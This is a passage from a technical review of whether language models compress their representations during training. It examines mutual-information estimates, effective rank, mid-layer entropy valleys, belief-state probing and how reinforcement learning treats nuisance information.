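| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | about 6,500 | compresses, but stays far from a ratio of 1 |

Conklin and colleagues think that Pythia 6.9B had too little training to reach the compression phase, and that the 1B model is too small for the amount of data it saw. The table and an earlier result in Conklin's thesis both fit this explanation. In the thesis, the entropy of the representations fell late in training in Pythia 410M, which had about 700 tokens per parameter. But the explanation came after the results, and the three families also differ in their data and training methods. In a fair test, researchers would predict which combinations of model size and amount of data lead to compression, then train one design at several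 sizes and on several amounts of data.

Size alone can't explain why some models don't compress, since the two smaller Pythia models compressed and the larger one did not. Conklin and Hosking, in the interview with Bhatia, link the missing 7 in the 1B model to a drop in performance below about 7 billion parameters. They also call the 7 a signature of learning going well, but Pythia 1.4B had it, and their paper reports that the Pythia models perform substantially worse than OLMo2.

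### What the estimate can register

The entropy of 100 weights is at most log₂ 100, so the measured information in any layer can't exceed about 6.6 bits. Identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits, and a passage of 512 tokens contains far more. Among the finished models that Conklin and colleagues examined, the highest I(X;T) for single tokens was 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit. That is well below the limit, so the limit doesn't flatten the one-token curves, but the curves leave out nearly all the information in the hidden states.

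*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* showed that a token's hidden state determines the whole text up to that point, including the token itself. When X is only the last token, the true I(X;T) therefore equals the entropy of that token and is the same at every checkpoint. The plots rise and fall with how clearly the hidden states of tokens with different labels differ in direction.

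Unlike binning with fixed intervals, measuring only direction is unaffected by uniformly shrinking the activations. But it is affected by other harmless changes, such as adding the same vector to every activation. For example, if two perpendicular vectors of length 1 both have the same vector of length 3 added at right angles to them, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9. The estimator then treats them as similar, although the next layer could subtract the added vector. Conklin and colleagues defend using cosines as standard practice in language processing, and cite evidence that a vector's length mostly reflects how common a word is. This justifies ignoring length, but doesn't address the effect of adding a shared vector.

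Averaging over layers also hides changes that cancel out. If the estimate rose in the early layers and fell by the same amount in the later ones, the plotted average would stay the same. The average isn't the information of any single representation, so results about a specific T, such as the data-processing inequality, apply to it only if they hold in each layer separately. Other researchers have studied transformers layer by layer and found different results for different training objectives.

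### A line in place of the frontier

The claim that language models approach optimal compression depends on knowing the bottleneck frontier. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, defines the frontier correctly, but the paper replaces it with the straight line I(X;T) = I(T;Y), where the optimality ratio is 1.

If X is the full context, no model can lie above this line, because T can't contain more information about the continuation than about the text it was computed from. But the frontier can be well below the line. For the string of zeros and ones in which each symbol repeats the last with probability 0.9, no summary of the past has a ratio above 0.64, so even a perfectly efficient model would seem far from optimal if judged by its distance from the line. Text is also hard to predict exactly, so part of a language model's distance from the line is due to the text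 rather than the model.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the line is generally looser than the true frontier, but say it is enough to illustrate the idea. They explain that calculating the true frontier would require finding the best possible encoder for natural language, which is the problem language models exist to solve. For single tokens and vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, they ran the iterative procedure from the 1999 paper. It converged to the point at which T holds all the information X contains about Y, at 0.7 on their normalised scale and far to the right of all the models. This result supports ignoring the flat part of the frontier, but it does not show that the frontier follows the line before it flattens. The frontier is guaranteed to do so only when the input determines the target.

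Cutting X to a few tokens causes a more serious problem, because the line is then no longer a limit. T still depends on the whole context, so it can contain information about Y that the shortened X lacks. For example, suppose the context is two tokens, each set by a fair coin toss, and the next token always repeats the first. If X is cut to the last token, it contains no information about Y, while T can contain one bit.

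| T stores | I(X;T), full context | I(X;T), last token only | I(T;Y) | Ratio, full context | Ratio, last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both tokens | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

The best summary is the first token alone, and it lies above the supposed limit. A representation that stores everything has a ratio of exactly 1, which would count as optimal compression. The table also shows how a model could appear to go through a compression phase without compressing anything. If training moved the model from the first row to the third, the shortened I(X;T) would fall from 1 bit to 0, even though the model kept one bit about its context throughout.

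Something similar may happen in real models. As a model learns to represent a token differently in different contexts, the activations for that token spread out, and the estimate of I(X;T) for single tokens can fall. Conklin's thesis describes this shift in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In the first 100,000 training steps, different tokens moved to separate regions of activation space. For most of the remaining steps, those regions overlapped more, while pairs and triples of tokens became easier to tell apart. BERT became more sensitive to context without an overall fall in entropy.

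I(X;T) also fell when X included three or four tokens, which counts against explaining the whole OLMo2 result this way. The same argument could apply to still longer contexts, but only if the model were replacing information about the last four tokens with information from further back. Conklin and colleagues estimate that most of the information they can measure concerns the last four tokens.

Longer labels also create a counting problem because they repeat less often in the sample. If every four-token context and every four-token continuation occurred only once, the entropy for each label would be the entropy of one token's weights, whether the label described the text before or after that token. The two estimates would then be equal, and the ratio would be exactly 1 for any network, even an untrained one. Real samples contain repetitions, so the effect is only partial, but it grows with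 the length of the label. This could explain at least part of why models lie closer to the line when X and Y include more tokens.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that four-token estimates are noisy, and say this noise explains why a few models cross the line. They consider estimates for up to three tokens reliable because the values begin to settle by about 5,000 samples. However, while many labels are still rare, an estimate can change slowly enough to look stable before it has settled. They used three-token labels for the plot in which finished models from six families cluster near the line. Randomly reassigning the continuations among the tokens would show how much rare labels affect the estimates, because T and Y would then share no information and any information still measured would come from the limited sample.

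### Correlations with benchmark scores

Even a poor estimate of mutual information could be useful if it predicted how well models perform. Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. They used one-token labels for the first three quantities below. For the last, they used 10,000 samples from a data set that pairs each prompt with an answer raters preferred and one they rejected, and estimated how much information T carries about whether it comes from the preferred or the rejected answer.

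| Quantity | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality, I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about preference | 0.76 |

Models with less measured information about the current token tended to score higher, as the bottleneck account predicts. Conklin and colleagues made the first three measurements on general web text, so the correlations don't depend on access to the benchmark questions. For instruction following alone, optimality did not predict scores (0.07), but information about preference did (0.39).

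But these are correlations between finished models that differ in many ways. Better models tend to be trained on more and cleaner data, and they may also represent context better, which would lower the one-token I(X;T) without any loss of information. Conklin and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters in a further analysis, but not for the amount or quality of the data. Many of the 47 models are also closely related, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases.

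The strongest correlation in the table is for a measure of how clearly the model's representations separate good answers from bad ones. This measure has little to do with compression, and one would expect a capable model to score high on it. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers in this data set are often the more relevant or more correct ones.

A comparison in Conklin's thesis controls for far more, because its 25 BERT models differ only in their random starting weights. It compares measurements at the end of pretraining with results after further training on specific tasks. The overall entropy of the representations did not significantly predict accuracy at judging sentiment (−0.15) or at deciding whether one sentence follows from another (0.04). The kind of information did predict accuracy. Models with a larger share of information about single tokens did better on sentiment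 (0.25), and those with a larger share about context did better on the second task (0.41). Entropy differs from the optimality ratio, so this result doesn't contradict the later correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that a more compressed model generalises better.

### Robustness checks

Conklin and colleagues repeated the OLMo2 7B measurement with 50 random directions instead of 100, and with two other collections of text, one of instructions and one of exam questions. The values changed, but each time the curve showed expansion followed by compression. All three OLMo2 sizes showed the same pattern when the researchers weighted tokens equally instead of by frequency.

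These checks make it unlikely that the pattern depends on the particular directions or texts. They don't test the estimates' accuracy, because they all use the same estimator, rescaling to length 1 and short contexts. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues' estimates were also stable, yet missed most of the information. A test like theirs, using artificial representations as wide as OLMo2's, could show whether the estimates show compression when no information is lost.

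Conklin and colleagues say that they estimate entropy for a given sample, which is useful for comparisons, and do not claim to measure the entropy of a model's true distribution. This is a reasonable defence of the curves, but it does not justify calling the models optimally compressed, because that depends on the actual amounts of information. As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or detailed published critique of the results.

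### Pretraining phases in other measures

The closest independent evidence uses a spectral measure, meaning a statistic calculated from the eigenvalues of a matrix of activations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and took the last layer's activations for the final token. They calculated how much these varied in each of the main directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, the effective rank is

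exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the variance, the rank is about 1.4.

They report three phases in OLMo2 and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, and the models' output was repetitive. The rank then grew two- to threefold and later shrank again. In OLMo2 7B, further rounds of growth and shrinkage followed. The middle layers showed the same phases as the last layer.

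Li and colleagues also link the phases to what the models learn. They compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data, usually five tokens or fewer. Agreement with this program rose during expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction that followed, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved throughout both phases. The researchers describe these links as mainly correlational.

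A fall in rank, like a fall in soft entropy, does not mean that information has been lost. If one direction's variance grows from 1 to 9 while another's stays at 1, the rank drops from 2 to 1.4, but no information is lost. Something similar happened in a small linear model that Li and colleagues built to explain the phases, where the rank fell because the stronger direction grew faster than the weaker one. This contraction occurred only when some tokens were more common than others, the model had fewer dimensions than tokens, and training used the usual prediction loss rather than squared error.

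The weaker directions still matter in real models. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in OLMo2 7B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 97% to 16%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy stayed at 97%.

The different measures give these sequences:

| Study | Measure | Models | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conklin and colleagues | Soft-entropy information, average of layers | OLMo2 7B and 32B, Pythia 1.4B | expansion, compression |
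| Conklin and colleagues | Same | Pythia 6.9B | expansion only |
| Conklin | Soft entropy of all activations | Pythia 410M | compression, expansion, compression |
| Conklin | Same | BERT | no overall compression |
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank, last layer | OLMo2 7B, Pythia | collapse, expansion, contraction |

The studies agree that contraction follows expansion in OLMo2 7B and several Pythia models. The early collapse appears in both Conklin's thesis and the study by Li and colleagues. It may be missing from BERT only because BERT's first checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart. For OLMo2 1B, Li and colleagues mention that effective rank increased with more pretraining, which fits the drift Conklin and colleagues saw.

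Conklin and colleagues and Li and colleagues disagree about Pythia 6.9B, which contracts according to effective rank but is still expanding according to soft entropy. The checkpoints come from the same model, so the difference must lie in what the two groups measured. One used only the final token and the last layer, while the other used every token and averaged the layers. The timing is also hard to compare, because Conklin and colleagues place the turn from expansion to contraction where the loss levels off, while Li and colleagues place it near the peak in agreement with short phrases, and these points need not coincide.

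Effective rank and I(X;T) again change differently after pretraining. Li and colleagues found that effective rank in an 8B model rose during training on example answers and on preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Conklin and colleagues found that such training changed I(X;T) very little.

Other research tracks features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable in the text. Conklin and colleagues cite *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (Ge and colleagues, 2025) as consistent with expansion and compression. A similar study, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), trained a single dictionary of features on several Pythia checkpoints to see which features they shared. Early features responded to specific tokens, such as the word fragment "-ans", while later ones responded to whole groups,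 such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued after accuracy had stopped improving. The order matches Conklin and colleagues' finding that models learn about single tokens first and context later. This evidence supports a change in what models represent but not a fall in I(X;T), because the appearance of abstract features does not show that the model has discarded the details.

There may also be more than two or three phases. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* compares the direction of change that would reduce the prediction loss with the one that would reduce the matrix-based entropy of the representations. During pretraining, the two directions repeatedly switched between aligned and opposed. These switches could be short cycles within one long expansion and one long contraction.

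A language model can learn general rules first and the details of individual examples later, whereas the bottleneck account expects late training to remove such details. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained very small transformers on six-word sentences from an artificial grammar with 60 words. A model that knew the grammar perfectly but remembered no particular sentence would need 20.9 bits to encode each one. At first, the number of bits the models needed fell towards this value for both training sentences and new ones. Later, as the two larger models memorized individual examples, it dropped below 20.9 for the training sentences and rose for the new ones.

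Those models saw the same sentences repeatedly for a million steps, while large language models often see most of their text only once. That difference may explain the reversal, but it also means that the sequence of phases in OLMo2 and Pythia could depend on how their developers trained them and may not be a general property of learning in transformers.

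## Measurements across the layers of trained transformers

Each layer of a transformer produces one activation vector per token, so researchers can measure how information changes from the first layer of a trained model to the last. The two-phase claim is instead about how information in the same layer changes during training. By the data-processing inequality, I(X;T) for a whole layer can never rise with depth, and it could fall even in a network with random weights, so a fall with depth would not show that training has a compression phase. It is more relevant to the 2015 proposal that successive layers drop whatever does not help to predict Y.

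The data processing inequality applies only to all of a layer's vectors together. Attention moves information between positions, so a single vector can gain information that it lacked one layer earlier. For example, if a word's identity moves to a neighbouring position and later moves back, the vector at the word's own position loses all of that information and then regains it, while the layer as a whole contains it throughout.

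### One design, three training objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) used the same data and starting weights to train transformers with six layers of 512 units on three tasks: translation, left-to-right language modelling (predicting the next word from the words before it) and masked language modelling (restoring hidden or replaced words from the context on both sides). For translation, they studied only the part of the network that reads the source sentence.

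Binning 512 units was not feasible, so they clustered the vectors instead. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster number and token. Each cluster contained 500 vectors on average, so sampling error matters much less than with bins. Apart from that error, the result is a lower bound, like the soft-entropy estimate. It can fall when vectors regroup by context, even if each vector still identifies its token.

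| Objective | Information about the input token, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | falls throughout |
| Translation | falls much less sharply |
| Masked | falls, then recovers in the top two layers |

These differences match what each task requires. A left-to-right model needs the current word only to predict what follows, whereas translation requires the word itself. A masked model has to output the word at the same position, so its top layers must identify that word. In the left-to-right and masked models, information about the output word also rose with depth. To separate input from output in the masked model, Voita and colleagues looked only at positions where a random token had replaced the original.

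They attribute the recovery in the masked model to information from other positions. The word's identity could also have stayed in its own vector in a form that the clustering missed. As a check, they counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, and the curves looked very similar to those from clustering. However, both methods depend on distances between vectors, so their agreement is better evidence that the vectors moved than that they lost information.

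The comparison is still useful because almost nothing but the objective varied, and the results held for two language pairs and several data set sizes. It supports the idea that Y determines which details are prominent in a representation. Conklin and colleagues found a related pattern in their 47 finished models, where a larger share of information about the tokens just before the current one correlated with better performance.

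### The compression valley

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) studied larger models using prompt entropy, the matrix-based entropy of the token vectors within one text. They measured similarity with dot products, so prompt entropy is low when most of the vectors' total squared length lies in a few directions. It is close to the logarithm of the effective rank that Li and colleagues measured, but it is computed over the tokens of one text rather than across many texts.

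Prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a pattern Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. The valley was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. Entropy stayed high in BERT and was fairly even across the layers of Mamba. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports the same pattern of high, then low, then high entropy in two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

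Skean and colleagues conclude that left-to-right training causes the valley. As further evidence, they found a valley in an image transformer trained to predict the next patch of a picture, but not in four image transformers trained with other objectives. However, these existing models also differed in other ways. Training one design on several objectives, as Voita and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

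They also measured Pythia 410M during training. Prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. This bears on the two-phase account, but unlike the OLMo2 trajectories, it shows no separate expansion before the compression. The two studies used different statistics, and Conklin and colleagues averaged over layers, which could hide a fall confined to the middle layers.

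*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the valley. In the middle layers of many language models, the first token's vector becomes much longer than the others. The paper proves that this creates one dominant direction and so lowers matrix-based entropy. In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, the long vector and the valley appeared at the same layers.

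Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Their entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If one vector grows to length 100 and the others stay the same, the entropy drops to 0.14 bits, although every vector still identifies its token.

The example also contradicts a claim by Skean and colleagues that matrix-based entropy is an upper limit on I(X;T). If the 100 vectors stood for 100 equally likely prompts, I(X;T) would be 6.6 bits, far above the supposed limit of 0.14.

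A long vector could also explain where in each block the entropy falls. Skean and colleagues found the sharpest drop after the residual connection adds a block's output to its input, which they interpret as the network filtering out information. But the long vector is in the residual stream, and normalisation gives all vectors a similar length before they enter the attention layer. The entropy would therefore be low in the residual stream and higher inside the block even if the network had filtered nothing out.

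According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), changing the normalisation can suppress these extreme activations. Measuring prompt entropy in a model modified this way would test the explanation. If the valley disappeared while the model performed equally well, the valley would be a side effect of the design and not a sign that the model needs to compress.

### Are the most compressed layers the most useful?

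Skean and colleagues also tested each layer's vectors as embeddings on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The researchers suggest that these layers discard noise while keeping relevant information.

The evidence that compression makes intermediate layers perform better is weak. BERT and Mamba also did best in intermediate layers, although neither has a deep valley in entropy. Skean and colleagues found a strong association between prompt entropy and task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M, but they measured it with distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and so cannot show whether the better layers had lower or higher entropy. A version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training on mathematics and step-by-step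 reasoning had higher prompt entropy than the original.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that the most compressed layers produce poor embeddings. They studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models trained to produce embeddings. They tested whether a linear classifier could identify each token from its vector, and how well each layer did on embedding tasks. They also tested whether a sentence was closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. For example, "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" should be closer to a rewording than to the same sentence with "outside" in place of "inside".

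Token identity was hardest to read around the middle of the network. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity was also weak between 40% and 60% of the network's depth, where prompt entropy was at its lowest or had just begun to rise. Performance recovered in later layers. On these measures, the middle layers made the wording less accessible without representing the meaning better.

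Both studies found that the last layer is usually not the best, and part of their disagreement may come from how they classify the other layers. Skean and colleagues count a layer at 70% of the depth as intermediate, while Rizwan and colleagues count it as part of the later recovery. The choice of tasks also matters, since Rizwan and colleagues saw no mid-depth dip for clustering or reranking search results, and Skean and colleagues included both in their average.

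The long first vector may also explain part of the dip, because Rizwan and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each text for most models. If the first vector has length 100 and is the same in every sentence, and each sentence has 19 other vectors of length 1, all perpendicular, then the averages for two unrelated sentences are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. In the paraphrase test, embeddings taken from the last token alone mostly levelled off in the middle layers instead of dipping, which fits this explanation. Leaving the first token out of the average would be an easy test.

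It cannot explain everything, since the token classifier worked on individual vectors. Low entropy is not necessary for the dip in performance, because one of the embedding models, in which attention runs in both directions, also had the dip although its entropy was roughly constant across layers.

The later recovery of token identity is evidence against a true bottleneck in the left-to-right models. Earlier positions in these models receive no information about later tokens, so anything about a token that its context does not predict can reach the upper layers only through the token's own vector. If a classifier can read that information in a later layer, the middle layers must have contained it in a form that a linear classifier could not read. In a masked model, neighbouring positions could instead have stored the information and returned it.

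### Bidirectional and left-to-right models

In *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate mutual information itself. They compared bidirectional models, which use the context on both sides of a word, with left-to-right models of up to 762 million parameters. They first fine-tuned the models (trained them further on specific tasks) using 16 data sets.

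Averaged over layers, the bidirectional models had higher estimates of both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) than the left-to-right models. They were also more accurate, with the best one averaging 84.7% on nine classification tasks, compared with 76.6% for the best left-to-right model. Kowsher and colleagues take this as evidence that retaining more information helps. If they are right, the result counts against the bottleneck account.

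Their method, FlowNIB, makes the estimates hard to interpret. It trains a small network on the activations of each layer to maximise

α Î(X;T) + (1 − α) Î(T;Y),

where α falls from 1 to 0. Each Î is an estimate from MINE divided by the square of an effective dimension, that of T for the input term and that of Y for the target term. The effective dimension is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions.

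The objective rewards information about the input first and information about the target later, so the schedule could produce the two phases in the information planes. The plotted path also tracks the small network's training, not the language model's original training. Kowsher and colleagues claim to prove that the method ends with the most compressed representation that still predicts the target. Their proof assumes some pressure to reduce I(X;T), but the objective rewards a higher I(X;T) whenever α is positive.

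Dividing by the squared effective dimension could also make a layer appear to lose information because its activations spread into more directions. If I(X;T) is 8 nats, the estimate is 2 at an effective dimension of 2 and 0.5 at an effective dimension of 4, a drop of three-quarters.

Kowsher and colleagues also argue mathematically that bidirectional representations contain at least as much information as unidirectional ones. This follows because they define a bidirectional representation as a left-to-right vector together with a right-to-left one, and adding a variable never reduces mutual information. BERT-style models instead compute a single vector per token from the whole context, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Kowsher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test text generation or models with billions of parameters.

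### Irrelevant details in the output

The output step might discard irrelevant information even if the layers do not. To test this in their vision-language models, Fedzechkina and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the logits, the scores a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it chooses one. Each question, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere, had a yes-or-no answer, so a perfect bottleneck for that question would keep at most 1 bit.

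The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Information available to the classifier | Type of image noise | Colour of the object asked about | Size of the object asked about | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 33% | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 100% | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 37% | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Logits for all variants of yes and no | 72% | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
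| As many top logits as the model has layers | 90% | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 100% | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the best hidden layer's results as close to the maximum, but accuracy on the four background attributes, which include colour and material, ranged from 65% to 87%, where guessing would give 50%. A linear classifier can miss information that is present, so these figures are lower limits on what the layer contains.

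The top two logits contain little beyond the answer. They barely reveal the type of noise, even though noise often changed the answer from yes to no. Irrelevant details reappear when the classifiers get more of the top logits, and a few dozen reveal the object's colour almost as well as the best hidden layer does. Many of the questions mentioned colour, so it was not always irrelevant, but the classifiers could also recover attributes that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately. The top logits therefore favour relevant information but still contain some that is irrelevant.

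The full list of logits can preserve nearly everything in the final hidden state, because a vocabulary has many more entries than the state has activations. Most of the information loss happens when someone cuts the list short or the model selects a single token. Selecting a token is a bottleneck, but it would exist in any model that outputs one token at a time, whether or not training had compressed its layers.

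Fedzechkina and colleagues also question whether the background details are irrelevant. A general-purpose model may next have to describe the whole image or answer a question about another object. If Y includes every possible continuation, keeping those details could be the best strategy, and a yes-or-no question cannot show how much a perfect bottleneck would discard.

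## Experiments in which the relevant information is known exactly

Nobody can list everything in a real text that helps to predict its continuation, so when a measure of T falls in a language model, the model may have dropped useless details, useful ones or nothing at all. If researchers generate artificial sequences with their own program, they can calculate what a perfect predictor has to know at each step and then look for it in the network's activations.

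### Belief states

Most of these experiments use hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in a repeating cycle. Its three hidden states are the three positions in the cycle.

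The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states given the past, written as a row vector b. After a symbol x, the new belief is

b′ = bMₓ / (sum of the entries of bMₓ),

where row i, column j of the matrix Mₓ is the probability that the model, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. For three different pasts, this gives:

| Symbols seen | Probability that a 0, a 1 or a random bit is due | Next symbol is 1 | Symbol after that is 1 |
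|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The next symbol is equally uncertain in all three cases, but the one after it is not.

The belief state also solves a bottleneck problem. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, pointed out that as β grows without limit, the best summary groups together inputs that lead to the same predictions. Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, proved this for the past and future of a sequence. When β is large, the 1999 formula assigns each past to the summary value whose predictions are closest to its own, so two pasts are grouped only if they lead to the same predictions. If the hidden Markov model has no redundant states, these are the pasts with the same belief state. In the three-symbol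 cycle, an observer who has worked out the position needs only log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, however long the past is.

Still and colleagues add that maximising prediction alone does not single out the belief state, because a complete copy of the past predicts equally well. Some penalty on the information kept, however small, is needed to favour the belief state over the copy. Ordinary training has no explicit penalty of this kind, so a network might contain the belief state along with much other information.

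### Finding belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers of 64 units, to predict the next symbol of such sequences. They used linear regression to predict the exact belief state from the residual stream. For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane within the 64-dimensional activations. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

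Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many with identical predictions for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs in the network matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. This supports Conklin and colleagues' decision to count the whole continuation as Y. No single layer contained the full belief state, and the regression worked only on the activations of all layers together.

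Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, also found belief states in recurrent networks and LSTMs, so the result does not depend on attention. Perfect prediction does not guarantee it, however, because a hand-built transformer predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

These experiments show that the networks contain the relevant information, but not that they discarded the rest. The models that generated the data had at most five hidden states. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could only hold a compressed version of it. They leave open what that version would keep.

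*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) later tracked the number of dimensions a transformer used during pretraining. Each combination of outputs from five independent processes became one of 432 symbols. A single belief about all five processes together varies in 242 dimensions, of which 135 are needed for 95% of the variance, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. During pretraining, the number of dimensions the transformer needed for 95% of its variance fell to about 10, and all five beliefs were still linearly recoverable. In an information plane based on effective rank, this would look like compression, but the network had lost nothing that helps to predict the sequence. When the processes were not quite independent, the network first settled on the small representation, which was slightly inaccurate in this case, and then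 slowly added dimensions to correct it.

### A reward that ignores part of the belief

The bottleneck account concerns what happens to information that the target does not require. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such information in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. In their main experiment, the hidden state has two independent parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable, each with three possible values. Each of the six symbols combines one of three task symbols with one of two nuisance symbols.

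They first trained four-layer transformers and two-layer GRUs to predict these sequences almost perfectly, which requires beliefs about both variables. They then trained the networks further to choose a symbol at a marker in the sequence, with a reward if the symbol matched the current task variable. The nuisance variable did not affect the reward.

Part of an observer's belief about the nuisance variable affects its prediction of the next symbol, and part affects only its predictions of later symbols. Two of the three nuisance states each usually emit their own symbol, and the third emits either symbol with equal probability. An observer who is sure of the third state and one who is split evenly between the other two therefore make the same prediction for the next symbol. Their predictions for later symbols differ because the first two states tend to produce runs of the same symbol.

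Li and colleagues measured three things separately, each as a ratio to its value before the further training:

- **Decodability:** how accurately a linear probe recovers the belief about the nuisance variable from the activations.
- **Use:** how much the decision changes between two sequences with the same task symbols and different nuisance symbols.
- **Variance share:** how much of the variance of the activations this belief accounts for.

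Information counts as erased if its decodability falls. It counts as rerouted if decodability stays high but use falls, meaning that the information is still in the network but no longer affects the decision. It counts as rescaled if only its share of the variance falls.

### Why variance cannot identify a loss

The variance share has to be separate from decodability and the effect of swapping activations between inputs, because it can change while they stay the same. Suppose a layer has activations t and the rest of the network computes the output g(t). If we replace t with Gt, where G is any invertible matrix, and replace g with a function that first applies G⁻¹, the output is still g(G⁻¹Gt) = g(t). Any linear probe can undo G in the same way, so decodability is unchanged, and so is the effect of swapping activations. But if the covariance matrix of t was Σ, the new one is GΣGᵀ, which can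 be any covariance matrix of the same rank, depending on G.

For example, if two independent activations have equal variance, multiplying one of them by 0.1 and the next layer's weight on it by 10 lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.06 without changing the network's behaviour. This geometric compression affects every measure based on the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, and the same rescaling changes the matrix-based entropy used by Skean and colleagues.

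Li and colleagues also did this to a trained network, shrinking the activations' response to the nuisance belief to a tenth of its original size and compensating at the output. The variance share changed by a factor of 20 to 100, while decodability and use stayed the same to within numerical precision.

Probes that penalise large weights can produce the same error. When the nuisance directions of an exact copy of the beliefs were shrunk to 3% of their size, an ordinary linear probe still had an R² of 0.954, but the R² of ridge regression, which includes such a penalty, fell to 0.139.

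Variance is still meaningful despite the proof, because normalisation inside a real transformer rules out most of these transformations as exact symmetries, so training settles on a particular variance share. But we cannot tell from that share alone whether information is missing.

### What happened to the nuisance information

The outcome depended on the training method. In reinforcement learning, one can add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's predictions. If κ is its strength, the best policy gives an answer a the probability

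π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(q(a)/κ),

where π₀ is the pretrained model's probability and q the expected reward. Two symbols with the same task part have equal expected rewards, so both are multiplied by the same factor. If the pretrained model preferred one of them three to one, the new model should too. That preference depends on the nuisance variable, so an anchored network has to keep using it.

The transformers in the main experiment gave these ratios:

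| Further training | Decodability, part affecting the next symbol | Decodability, part affecting only later symbols | Use | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, κ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Anchored methods, κ = 0.04 or similar | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised training on example answers | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
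| Answers given in new symbols | 0.94–0.99 | 0.57–0.88 | none | 0.001–0.07 |
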